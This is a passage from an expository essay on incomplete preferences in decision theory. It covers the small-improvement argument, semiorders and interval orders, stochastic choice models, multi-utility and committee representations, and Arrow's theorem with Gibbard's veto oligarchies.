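Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of basic relation. If strict preference is basic and indifference means its absence, the graduate is indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, but prefers A+ to A. If we define x ≿ y as "not y ≻ x", then for her A ≿ B and B ≿ A+, but not A ≿ A+. Her weak preference is complete but intransitive, which makes transitivity seem doubtful. Completeness seems obvious on this definition, because violating it would require preferring x to y and y to x at once, which violates asymmetry.

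If weak preference is basic, and a judgement she may or may not make, she holds A+ to be at least as good as A but makes no judgement comparing B with either. Her weak preference is then transitive but incomplete. Under this description transitivity seems safe and completeness seems doubtful, though her strict preferences are the same under both descriptions.

| Basic relation | B compared with A and with A+ | Weak preference complete? | Weak preference transitive? |
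|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference | Indifference | Yes | No |
| Weak preference | Gap | No | Yes |

But Raleigh's question is about more than wording. If indifference is a judgement that two options are equally good, the graduate either makes that judgement about law and music or does not. Suppose she says that music is exactly as good as law, and exactly as good as law with the raise, but that law is better with the raise than without it. These judgements are hard to combine, unless she can't detect small differences or thinks, like Temkin, that different features matter in different comparisons. She avoids this difficulty if she says that she can't rank music against either legal career.

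So how a person describes her own thinking is relevant evidence, though it won't always support a gap. According to Raleigh, a study by Messerli and Reuter suggests that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in hard cases.

### Objections to the premises

Orthodox decision theorists can keep both completeness and premise 4 by denying that a rational person could satisfy the first three premises. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all of these judgements. If the graduate can't tell which career is better, she should conclude only that she is uncertain. On this view there is a complete ranking, but she doesn't know where music belongs in it.

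Ignorance explains the example well. Suppose she thinks the musical career might be better or worse than the legal one by as much as a raise of $20,000 a year is worth. An extra $1,000 makes law slightly more likely to be the better career, but leaves her almost as uncertain as before.

Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation when preferences are matters of taste. Someone who has just tried a cup of tea and a cup of coffee may have no preference between them, and still have none if the coffee improves slightly. It is hard to say what she doesn't know, because she already has the evidence about what she likes. Regan's view also assumes that a preference is a judgement that a person could get wrong. If a preference is a disposition to choose or to trade, uncertainty may explain why someone lacks one, but it doesn't show that she has one.

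Ignorance also becomes a less plausible explanation as the improvement gets larger. If even a $50,000 raise leaves the graduate without a preference, she must know very little about her own ranking. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines variations of this kind, which at first seem more promising than the original argument. The paper's conclusion doesn't depend on whether options can be strictly incomparable. It argues that an option combining a good feature with a bad one need not be positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall.

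Broome discussed another possibility in 1997, that "better than" is vague. Just as a man with little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that A+ is better than B. If so, premise 3, read as a claim about which career is better, is not clearly true. One standard theory of vagueness is based on all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. Each precise version of "better than" fixes how much extra salary would make up for giving up music, and so ranks all three careers. On every version, A+ is better than B or B is better than A, as negative transitivity requires, but neither comparison holds on every version. On this theory, it is therefore true that at least one comparison holds, but neither comparison is true by itself.

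In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) concludes that the argument does not establish incomparability in a strict sense, because it fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. A rival theory of vagueness holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that no one can know. On that view, the appeal to vagueness becomes a version of the appeal to ignorance.

Defenders of gaps can reply that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases. We can harmlessly settle by decree whether a man with little hair is bald, but the graduate would not accept a decree about law and music as an answer to her question. This is only weak evidence against vagueness, since the difference may arise just because her career matters more to her than the definition of baldness.

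Even if treating "better than" as vague preserves its completeness, the graduate's clear preferences still violate negative transitivity. Her clear preferences are those that hold on every precise version of "better than". A+ is better than A on all of them, but how B compares with either varies between versions. Her clear preferences therefore still fit the first three premises, and describing them requires a relation that allows this pattern, such as agreement among several utility functions.

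Chang accepts that the graduate prefers neither career and does not find them equal, but she thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth way for two options to compare, rather than incomparable. Derek Parfit's "roughly comparable" and James Griffin's "rough equality" are similar ideas, and according to Raleigh, Espinoza regards both as equivalent to parity.

Chang supports parity with her chaining argument. Adapted to the two careers, it starts with a musical career so miserable that it is clearly worse than A, and improves it in small steps until it becomes B. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then A and B must be comparable. But the small-improvement argument implies that neither is better and they are not equal, so some fourth relation must hold between them.

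In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap, because taking one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else. Chang had anticipated the objection, but Elson thinks her argument is still open to it. Negative transitivity fails whether or not Chang is right about parity, since an agent who regards A and B as on a par prefers neither, and the raise still doesn't make her prefer A+ to B.

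In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) reject incomparability. They hold that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one is at least as good as the other, and that the same principle applies to every comparative expression in natural language, such as "taller". The condition presumably excludes things to which a comparative does not apply, as "heavier" does not apply to numbers. They argue that the principle explains why several patterns of inference seem obviously valid, that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences, and that the best-known arguments against it are weaker than they seem. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues note that researchers who study the semantics of comparatives widely assume the principle, although many philosophers reject it.

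Some of their arguments also use Strong Monotonicity, the principle that a good thing is always better than a thing that is not good. This principle threatens the small-improvement argument. Suppose that A+ is just good enough to count as a good career and A falls just short. If B is a good career, it is better than A. If B is not a good career, A+ is better than B. So either A+ is better than B or B is better than A, as negative transitivity requires of "better than".

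*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One possible response is to reject the principle. If law and music are good in very different ways, perhaps a musical career that is only just good need not be better than a legal career that only just falls short. But it sounds close to contradictory to say that one career is good and another is not, yet the good one is no better.

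Raleigh takes Dorr and colleagues to be arguing that preferences, too, are necessarily complete. He contrasts this with Broome's 2004 view that the linguistic evidence supports transitivity but not completeness. A principle about "better than" would not by itself imply that the graduate has a preference. One career may be at least as good as the other without her knowing which, so someone who accepts the principle still has to explain why she prefers neither and why the raise doesn't change that.

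## Preferences that ignore small differences

Negative transitivity can fail even when an agent is comparing very similar things. Suppose someone enjoys coffee more the sweeter it tastes, at least within the range on offer, but can't taste a difference of 1.5 grams of sugar or less. She has no preference between a cup with 7 grams and a cup with 8, or between 8 and 9. But she prefers 9 to 7, because she can taste a difference of 2 grams. Negative transitivity would then require her to prefer 9 to 8 or 8 to 7, and she has neither preference. She judges all three cups by sweetness alone, so judging options on a single scale is not enough to satisfy the axiom.

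According to Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, the economist Armstrong was one of the first to argue, in 1939, that indifference is not always transitive. The best-known example comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, with sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The subject prefers the first cup to the last but is indifferent between each cup and the next. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for such preferences and showed that they are substantially equivalent to a utility scale with just noticeable differences. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes simplified the axioms in 1958. In 1970, Fishburn let the threshold vary from option to option.

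In *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, Jamison and Lau (1973) point out that economists who assume weak orders also assume people have "virtually perfect discriminating power". Luce's theory drops that assumption but still uses a single scale.

### Semiorders and interval orders

In Scott and Suppes's version, a strict preference is a semiorder if it meets three conditions for all options w, x, y and z.

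- Irreflexivity: not x ≻ x.
- Intervality: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- Semitransitivity: if w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

An interval order only has to satisfy irreflexivity and intervality, which together imply that strict preference is transitive. If w ≻ x and x ≻ z, intervality gives w ≻ z or x ≻ x, and irreflexivity rules out x ≻ x, so w ≻ z. Asymmetry follows, because if w ≻ x and x ≻ w, transitivity would give w ≻ w, which irreflexivity rules out.

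Semitransitivity restricts negative transitivity to cases where w is preferred to y and some option x lies between them, with w ≻ x and x ≻ y. The coffee drinker prefers 9 grams to 7, but she doesn't violate semitransitivity, because she prefers neither 9 grams to 8 nor 8 to 7. If she also has an 11-gram cup, she prefers 11 grams to 9 and 9 to 7, so semitransitivity requires any other cup to be worse than the 11-gram cup or better than the 7-gram cup.

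Both kinds of order also have a numerical definition. In a semiorder, each option has a score u, and there is a fixed positive threshold δ such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. In an interval order, each option has an interval of scores, and x ≻ y exactly when the bottom of x's interval is higher than the top of y's. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) interprets the two ends as a lower and an upper utility value, and the distance between them as a perceptual threshold. A semiorder is an interval order whose intervals can all have the same length. For the coffee drinker, the intervals are 1.5 grams long:

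| Cup | Interval | Preferred to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 grams | 6.25 to 7.75 | neither |
| 8 grams | 7.25 to 8.75 | neither |
| 9 grams | 8.25 to 9.75 | 7 grams |

A fixed threshold satisfies the axioms. For semitransitivity, suppose w ≻ x and x ≻ y. Then w's score exceeds y's by more than 2δ, so any option z that isn't more than δ below w must be more than δ above y.

We can construct the intervals for an interval order on a finite set by listing, for each option, the options that the agent likes less. Intervality implies that of any two lists, one contains the other. If this failed for the lists of w and y, w's list would have some x that y's list lacks, and y's list would have some z that w's list lacks. Then w ≻ x and y ≻ z, but neither w ≻ z nor y ≻ x, which violates intervality. We can therefore number the different lists from shortest to longest, starting at 0. Each option's interval runs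 from the number of its own list to the number of the longest list that omits it. An option y is on x's list exactly when x's interval begins after y's ends, as the definition requires.

The three cups have only two different lists. The lists for the 7-gram and 8-gram cups are empty, and the list for the 9-gram cup contains only the 7-gram cup. The method gives the 7-gram cup the interval from 0 to 0, the 8-gram cup the interval from 0 to 1, and the 9-gram cup the interval from 1 to 1.

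Semiorders are harder to represent numerically because the same threshold δ must apply to every pair. If x is strictly preferred to y, then u(x) must exceed u(y) + δ, and if neither is preferred, their scores must differ by at most δ. On a finite set, these conditions form a finite system of linear inequalities, and Scott later simplified the proof by showing that the axioms guarantee a solution.

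The theorem can fail on an infinite set. Suppose someone always prefers an extra year of life, and prefers living forever to any finite number of years. Her preferences are asymmetric and negatively transitive, and she has an ordinary utility function, which could assign 1 − 1/n to n years and 1 to living forever. But with a fixed threshold δ, every extra year must add more than δ to the score, so the scores grow without limit and no real number is high enough for living forever. *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) extends the theorem to infinite sets by allowing scores from number-like systems other than the real numbers. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) keeps the threshold but weakens the definition of a representation to cover some semiorders that the original theorem leaves out.

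A fixed threshold is less restrictive than it sounds, because the theorist can choose the scale. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* explains Weber's law of 1834, under which the smallest noticeable increase is proportional to the starting level. A drinker who notices only increases of more than 20 per cent has a larger threshold in grams for sweeter cups. But if the score is the logarithm of grams, her threshold is the same for every cup, and her preferences form a semiorder.

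Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, reports later work showing that a relation is a semiorder exactly when some set of intervals represents it without any interval containing another. An interval order that isn't a semiorder therefore needs an option whose interval contains another's. Suppose the coffee drinker has tasted the cups with 7, 9 and 11 grams, but knows only that a fourth contains between 6 and 12. The fourth cup's interval contains the other three, so she has no preference between it and any of them. This violates semitransitivity, because she prefers 11 to 9 and 9 to 7, but prefers neither 11 to the fourth cup nor the fourth cup to 7.

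### Two forbidden patterns

These two classes can also be recognised without numbers, by looking at four options at a time. Biró and Boone (2025) state the theorems, which use two patterns, in *Semiorders Induced by Uniform Random Points*.

- Two separate pairs: w ≻ x and y ≻ z, with no preference between either member of one pair and either member of the other.
- A chain and a loner: x ≻ y ≻ z, with no preference between w and any of the three.

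A strict partial order is an interval order exactly when it never contains two separate pairs, where x is preferred to y and z to w, but neither x nor y is ranked against z or w. It is a semiorder exactly when it also never contains three alternatives ranked in a chain and a fourth that is not ranked against any of them.

We can use this to count the interval orders and semiorders on four labelled options. There are 219 strict partial orders. Four options can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and either option in each pair can be the preferred one, so 12 of the 219 consist of two separate pairs. Another 24 consist of a chain of three options and a fourth unrelated to them, since there are four choices for the unrelated option and six ways to order the rest. Subtracting the 12 leaves 207 interval orders, and subtracting the 24 as well leaves 183 semiorders. The On-Line Encyclopedia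 of Integer Sequences gives the same totals in *Number of labeled interval orders on n elements* and *Semiorders on n elements*.

| Class | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Weak orders | 13 | 75 |
| Semiorders | 19 | 183 |
| Interval orders | 19 | 207 |
| Strict partial orders | 19 | 219 |

Of the strict partial orders on four options, 144 violate negative transitivity. A fixed threshold can account for 108 of them, and thresholds that vary between options can account for another 24. The remaining 12, which consist of two separate ranked pairs, fit no threshold. With three options, every strict partial order is a semiorder, so preferences over three options can never rule out a threshold as the reason for an agent's missing preferences.

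### Telling thresholds from gaps

The small-improvement argument uses only three options, so a threshold can always account for its pattern. If law (A) scores 0, music (B) scores 0.6 and law with the $1,000 raise (A+) scores 1.2, a threshold of 1 gives exactly the graduate's preferences.

But B's score must then lie strictly between those of A and A+, since A+ is more than δ above A and B is within δ of both. She would have to value music more than law, but by less than she values an extra $1,000 a year. That valuation is implausibly exact for someone who finds the careers so hard to compare.

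More options make the threshold explanation harder to defend. Suppose she prefers a legal career with a $2,000 raise to one with a $1,000 raise, and prefers that to one with no raise, but has no preference between a musical career and any of the three. No fixed threshold fits a chain of three options with a fourth that is unranked against each of them. A variable threshold still might, if her idea of a musical career is so vague that its interval overlaps the intervals of all three legal careers.

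Suppose that a music school also offers her an extra $1,000 a year. She prefers music with this grant (B+) to music without it (B), but still has no preference between music, with or without the grant, and either A or A+. Her preferences now form two separate pairs, so no set of intervals fits them. A+'s interval must begin above the end of A's, and B+'s above the end of B's. If A+'s interval begins at least as high as B+'s, it begins above the end of B's, so she prefers A+ to B. If B+'s begins higher, it begins above the end of A's, so she prefers B+ to A. Either result contradicts the assumption that she has no preference between the two careers.

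This gives a test for whether a missing preference could come from a threshold. We improve both options and see whether a preference appears across the pairs. If A+ ≻ A and B+ ≻ B, but the agent ranks no A-option against any B-option, her missing preferences can't all come from thresholds on one scale. The funder could also fail this test if she prefers $1,075 to $1,080 and $955 to $950, but can't rank an amount that is too small against one that is too large.

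The test assumes that how finely an agent discriminates depends on each option separately, but it could also depend on which options she is comparing. Someone might notice a tiny difference in length between two vertical lines, or between two horizontal lines, but be much less accurate when comparing a vertical line with a horizontal one. She could then rank the two vertical lines and the two horizontal lines, but not any vertical line against a horizontal one, even though length is a single scale. In the same way, the graduate could have one complete scale for careers and find it easier to compare two legal careers than a legal career with a musical one. This is a version of the appeal to ignorance, and to rule it out we would need some reason to think that she isn't just comparing the careers badly.

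Passing the test doesn't show that a threshold is the cause, either. Suppose a person ranks three drinks by two criteria. From best to worst, the order is a, c, b on the first and b, a, c on the second. If she prefers one drink to another exactly when it ranks higher on both, she prefers a to c and has no other preferences, just like the coffee drinker with a, b and c as the 9-, 8- and 7-gram cups. *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* cites a result of Rabinovitch which implies that every finite semiorder can arise in this way from at most three rankings.

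### Whether the score is the real preference

A defender of the original axioms can object that the scores give the coffee drinker's real preferences. On this view, she likes sweeter coffee, so she prefers 8 grams to 7 even though she doesn't notice the difference. The scores form a weak order, and she departs from it only because her perception is limited. Suzuki's terms fit this view. He treats weak orders as a model of "global rationality" and semiorders as a model of bounded rationality, meaning rationality within the limits of what a person can perceive and work out.

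An observer can recover the ranking from her strict preferences, which strengthens the objection. She prefers 9 to 7 but not to 8, which suggests that 8 is above 7. She prefers 9 to 7 but doesn't prefer 8 to 7, which suggests that 9 is above 8. In any semiorder, comparing two options by how each relates to third options produces a ranking that may include ties.

The reply is that this ranking may not guide, or show up in, any direct choice between 7 and 8 grams. She doesn't judge the 8-gram cup to be better, she wouldn't pay a cent to swap, and if she had to choose, she might take either. So she has no preference between them, whether preference is read as a judgement or as a disposition to choose or trade. The recovered ranking also depends on which other cups there are. If those two cups were the only ones, her preferences wouldn't rank one above the other.

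*Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) also assumes that a hidden utility function influences the preferences a person reports. It allows that the function may be approximate, that she may know it only imperfectly, and that it may omit some of what influences her reports. If the function omits part of what she cares about, there is little reason to consider it her true preference.

I think the objection succeeds only if she cares about the quantity itself.

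If she wants a sweet taste, she gains nothing from one extra gram, which she can't taste, but she does gain from two. If the cups instead held a medicine and she wanted as large a dose as possible, she would prefer 8 grams to 7 as soon as she read the labels. Her preferences would then form a weak order.

### Sharp thresholds and random error

A fixed threshold implies that the coffee drinker suddenly goes from having no preference at a difference of 1.5 grams to having one at 1.51 grams. Real choices tend to change more gradually, so many theorists model imperfect discrimination as random error instead. *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan, 2017) uses the term "Fechner representation" for a model in which each option has a utility and the probability of choosing a over b never falls as u(a) − u(b) rises.

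*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) compares two models. In the threshold model, the agent chooses the better option if the utilities differ by more than σ, and otherwise may say she can't tell them apart. In the random model, she has to choose, and she values each option at its utility plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The probability that she takes z over y is then Φ((u(z) − u(y)) / (√2 σ)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

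If utility is the number of grams and σ is 1.5, she takes 8 grams over 7 about 68 per cent of the time, and 9 over 7 about 83 per cent of the time. Between two identical cups, she takes each half the time. Benavoli and colleagues interpret the random model as describing how someone chooses when they can't tell two options apart but have to pick one.

Whether these choices satisfy negative transitivity depends on how the observer defines preference. If she prefers whichever cup she takes more than half the time, she prefers 9 to 8 and 8 to 7, and her preferences form a weak order. If she must take a cup more than 76 per cent of the time to count as preferring it, she prefers 9 to 7 but has no preference between 8 and either of them, which is almost the same pattern that the 1.5-gram threshold produced. The frequencies don't show why she sometimes takes the less sweet cup. She might be making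 mistakes, or she might have no preference and pick at random. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) develops a method for separating these explanations.

Luce proposed a model of each kind, and Horan argues that they have opposite weaknesses. The 1956 threshold model doesn't predict what an agent will do when two options are too close to tell apart. In Luce's 1959 model, she chooses each option with a probability proportional to its utility, so she sometimes chooses even a terrible option. In Horan's combined model, the agent first eliminates any option that is clearly worse than another on offer, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their utilities. If utilities are weights in grams, she never takes 7 grams when 9 is available, but takes 8 over 7 with probability 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

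If the same Fechner function applies to every pair, random error can't explain two separate pairs any better than a threshold can. A+'s utility advantage over B plus B+'s advantage over A equals A+'s advantage over A plus B+'s advantage over B. At least one of the first two advantages must therefore be as large as the smaller of the last two. If the graduate takes A+ over A and B+ over B 90 per cent of the time, she must also take A+ over B, or B+ over A, at least 90 per cent of the time. If she splits about evenly both between A+ and B and between B+ and A, a single scale with the same random error for every pair can't explain her choices.

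## Preferences described by several utility functions

The graduate prefers A+ to A and B+ to B but has no preference between either legal career and either musical one. No single scale with thresholds can explain these preferences, but two rankings can. Suppose she ranks the careers by security and by enjoyment, and prefers one career to another exactly when it is higher in both rankings.

| Place | By security | By enjoyment |
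|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B+ |
| Second | A | B |
| Third | B+ | A+ |
| Fourth | B | A |

Every ranking puts A+ above A and B+ above B. The rankings differ on the other four pairs, so she has no preference in any of those.

A preference that comes from agreement among rankings is always a strict partial order. It is asymmetric because no ranking puts x above y and y above x. It is transitive because if every ranking puts x above y and y above z, every ranking puts x above z. But it need not be negatively transitive. For example, the graduate prefers A+ to A, but not every ranking puts A+ above B, and not every ranking puts B above A.

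### Every strict partial order comes from rankings

Dushnik and Miller (1941) proved the converse in *Partially Ordered Sets*. For every strict partial order, on a set of any size, there is a collection of linear orders (rankings without ties) such that x ≻ y exactly when x ranks above y in all of them.

The proof uses Szpilrajn's theorem that we can extend any strict partial order to a linear one. If the agent has no preference between x and y, we can choose which of the two ends up higher, because putting x above y would create a cycle only if y were already above x. So for each pair that the agent doesn't rank, we include one linear order with x above y and another with y above x. Since all the linear orders keep her original preferences, she prefers x to y exactly when x is above y in every one of them.

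This method gives the graduate eight linear orders, two for each unranked pair, although two in total are enough. Dushnik and Miller define the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of linear orders that is enough to describe it. They show that the dimension is finite whenever the set of options is finite, and that every number is the dimension of some partial order.

They also prove that two linear orders are enough if and only if we can give each option an interval so that x ≻ y exactly when x's interval contains y's. For the graduate, the intervals could run from −4 to 2 for A+, −3 to 1 for A, −2 to 4 for B+, and −1 to 3 for B. Interval orders use intervals differently, and her preferences don't form one.

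The dimension is a poor guide to how many things an agent cares about, because linear orders have no ties. A single utility function represents the preferences of the traveller with three equally good biographies, but representing them by agreement takes two linear orders, which rank the biographies in opposite ways.

If we allow ties, several utility functions can also distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Let x ≿ y hold when every function assigns x at least as high a number as y. The agent is indifferent between x and y when every function assigns them equal numbers, and she has a preferential gap when one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher. She strictly prefers x to y when at least one function ranks x higher and none ranks it lower.

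Every reflexive and transitive weak preference has a representation of this kind. For each option z, define a function that equals 1 at x if x ≿ z and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so no function is lower at x than at y. Conversely, suppose no function is lower at x than at y. The function for y equals 1 at y by reflexivity, so it also equals 1 at x, which means that x ≿ y.

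### A committee with vetoes

The utility functions could represent criteria, as they do for the graduate, or an observer's incomplete knowledge of someone's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods that start with every ranking compatible with what a person has said so far and infer a preference only if it holds in all of them. More questions may then settle how two options compare, but when options are unranked because criteria conflict, they can remain so however much the observer learns.

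The researcher John Wentworth gives a third interpretation in *Why Subagents*. He treats each utility function as a member of a committee that makes a trade only if nobody objects. In his example, the committee prefers a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms.

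| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The pepperoni member vetoes trading a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse trade. So if the only trade on offer is between these two pizzas, the committee keeps the one it started with. If it starts with cheese, it accepts whichever single-topping pizza is offered first and then refuses the other.

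An indifferent agent would swap pepperoni for mushroom and back again if the swaps were free. The committee refuses both swaps. Wentworth therefore objects to representing it with a one-way utility function, which might give pepperoni 1 and mushroom 2. The committee has a settled disposition to keep what it has, but such a function makes it look as if the committee has a hidden preference.

This disposition goes beyond the preference relation, which shows only that the committee prefers neither pizza to the other. One reader asked which the committee would take if it had no pizza and had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the answer, which depends on how the committee works internally.

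Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any "consistent" preferences, meaning preferences without cycles. But unanimous agreement is always transitive, so no committee can represent an agent that prefers a to b and b to c but has no preference between a and c, even though these preferences have no cycle. Wentworth avoids the problem by counting a chain of preferences from a to c as a preference for a over c.

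A committee may need more than two members. Suppose there are three toppings, pepperoni, mushroom and olives, and the agent compares only pizzas with one or two of them. It prefers a two-topping pizza to a one-topping pizza if the first includes the topping on the second, and has no other preferences. If members have no ties, some member must rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive, because the agent doesn't prefer mushroom-and-olive to pepperoni. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive, and some member must rank olive above pepperoni-and-mushroom. No member can do two of these. For example, every member ranks mushroom-and-olive above mushroom and pepperoni-and-olive above pepperoni, so a member who also ranked pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive and mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive would have to rank pepperoni above itself. The committee therefore needs three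 members. This is the three-member case of the construction that Dushnik and Miller use to produce orders of every dimension.

Wentworth uses committees mainly because they can represent preferences that depend on history. He imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. As preferences between cities, these violate asymmetry. The violation disappears if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different options. The traveller can't move directly between these two options, so never has to rank them.

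*Why Not Subagents?* describes the world's financial markets as the example that first interested its author. He wondered what utility function they have and concluded that they have none, because how a market trades depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. If someone pays the market $5,000 for five shares, different traders could supply the shares and receive the money, and which traders do so can affect later trades.

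Another reader objected that this account depends mostly on the veto, not on the existence of subagents. If the mushroom member could strip the pizza back to cheese whenever it had no mushrooms, and the pepperoni member could do the same when it had no pepperoni, the committee would have the same two members but would no longer keep a one-topping pizza. Wentworth agreed that the structure matters most. He also suggests that people really consist of negotiating subagents, but the representation theorem can't support that claim, because every strict partial order has a committee that represents it, whatever produces the agent's behaviour, and usually many different committees fit equally well. *Why Not Subagents?* also argues that the members would tend to make contracts that complete the committee's preferences, but this depends on whether gaps in those preferences leave the committee worse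 off.

Unanimity also prevents cycles, which weaker voting rules can allow. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified method that counts one option as at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on two of three criteria and less than two points lower on the third. The method leaves (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0) incomparable, because the second is higher on two criteria but two points lower on the third. When all differences are less than two points, the limit on the third criterion has no effect, so the method can produce the same cycles as a simple majority of criteria.

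### Arrow's theorem and Gibbard's oligarchies

A committee could avoid gaps by using a rule other than unanimity. Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits which rules are possible if the committee's preference must be asymmetric and negatively transitive. The theorem assumes at least three options and a finite committee of at least two members, each of whom ranks the options in levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a rule that turns the members' rankings into the committee's preference.

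- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the members might have.
- Social Ordering: the committee's preference is always a weak order.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the committee.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the committee's preference between x and y depends only on how each member ranks x against y.
- Non-Dictatorship: no member is such that the committee strictly prefers x to y whenever that member does.

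No rule satisfies all five. So if a rule satisfies the first four, one member is a dictator.

The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed to escape this result by giving up the transitivity of social indifference. Allan Gibbard showed how little that achieves. He proved the result while still a student, in a paper for a Harvard seminar in 1968–69, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*. Suppose we keep the other conditions but require only that the committee's strict preference be transitive. As Gibbard (2014) states in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, the rule must then be a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the veto that each member of the old Polish parliament held. There is exactly one group of members with two powers:

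- if everyone in the group strictly prefers x to y, so does the committee, whatever the other members think;
- if anyone in the group strictly prefers x to y, the committee does not strictly prefer y to x.

A dictator is an oligarchy with one member, and Wentworth's committee is an oligarchy that includes everyone.

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, gives a proof that also covers committees that leave some pairs of options unranked. A group is decisive if the committee always adopts its unanimous strict preferences. By Weak Pareto the whole committee is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose someone in G prefers x to y but the committee prefers y to x. Add a third option, w. Everyone in G ranks x above w. Those in G who prefer x to y also rank w above y, while the rest of G ranks y above w. Members outside G rank w above both x and y. Since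 G is decisive, the committee prefers x to w. It also prefers y to x, so by transitivity it prefers y to w. Only the rest of G shares that preference, and everyone else prefers w to y. By a lemma based on Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, a group that prevails over everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair. The rest of G would then be decisive, which contradicts the assumption that G is the smallest decisive group. So the committee can't prefer y to x when any member of G prefers x to y, which means that every member of G has a veto.

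Negative transitivity leads to a dictator. A weak order has a transitive strict preference, so there must be an oligarchy. Suppose it has two or more members. Let one of them rank A+ first, A second and B third, and let the others rank B first, A+ second and A third. They all prefer A+ to A, so the committee does too. Negative transitivity then requires the committee to prefer A+ to B or B to A. But the members who rank B first veto a preference for A+ over B, and the remaining member vetoes a preference for B over A. The oligarchy can therefore have only one member, the dictator.

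When members of the oligarchy disagree about two options, the committee has no strict preference between them. If the committee's weak preference must be complete, it is indifferent between the two, as in Gibbard's case. If its weak preference must be transitive but can be incomplete, Weymark shows that the committee leaves them unranked.

Weymark also shows when unanimity is the only possible rule. Suppose the rule satisfies Unrestricted Domain and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and the committee's weak preference is transitive but possibly incomplete. Suppose also that the rule treats all members alike, so that exchanging their rankings changes nothing, and that if no member ranks x below y, the committee holds x at least as good as y, and strictly prefers it if some member does. Then the committee holds x at least as good as y exactly when every member does, as in Wentworth's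 committee.

Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power and ranking many options. As a rough illustration, if the members of an oligarchy have independent random rankings without ties, two members agree on half of all pairs on average, three agree on a quarter, and ten agree on about one pair in 500.

In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), Gibbard calls a system of vetoes for a society "vastly unsatisfactory". Under such a system, a few people could block any change. Vetoes seem less objectionable when one person's criteria hold them, because no one loses a fair share of power if concerns about security can block a more enjoyable career.

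A single person might also escape the dilemma in a way that Arrow thought a society couldn't. His framework uses only the members' rankings of the options, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. The graduate can add security and enjoyment together, and so rank every career without making either criterion a dictator, but only if she can say how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. The undecided shopper lacked such an exchange rate between rice and oil.

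### Several utility functions for gambles

Rankings are not enough when the options are lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. The standard theory of choice between lotteries, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, includes completeness as an axiom. They accept it only "for the moment" in a passage quoted by Cailloux and Destercke. In another passage, which opens Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2022), they allow that it may be more realistic to include people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

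In 1962 Aumann went further. He thought that completeness, like some other axioms of utility theory, describes real life inaccurately. Unlike those axioms, he thought, it is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality, and he questioned whether rationality requires a person to compare every two lotteries. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, one expected to add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and the other 15 years at 90 per cent. If she multiplies years by quality, the first treatment scores higher, 14 to 13.5. If she squares the quality to give it more weight, the second scores higher, about 12.2 to 9.8. She may see no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

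In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed what remains of expected utility without completeness. They assume that weak preference over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes is reflexive and transitive, and add two conditions.

- Independence: p ≿ q holds exactly when it still holds after we mix both lotteries with any third lottery r in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if p ≿ q holds all along a sequence of pairs of lotteries, it also holds for the pair that the sequence approaches.

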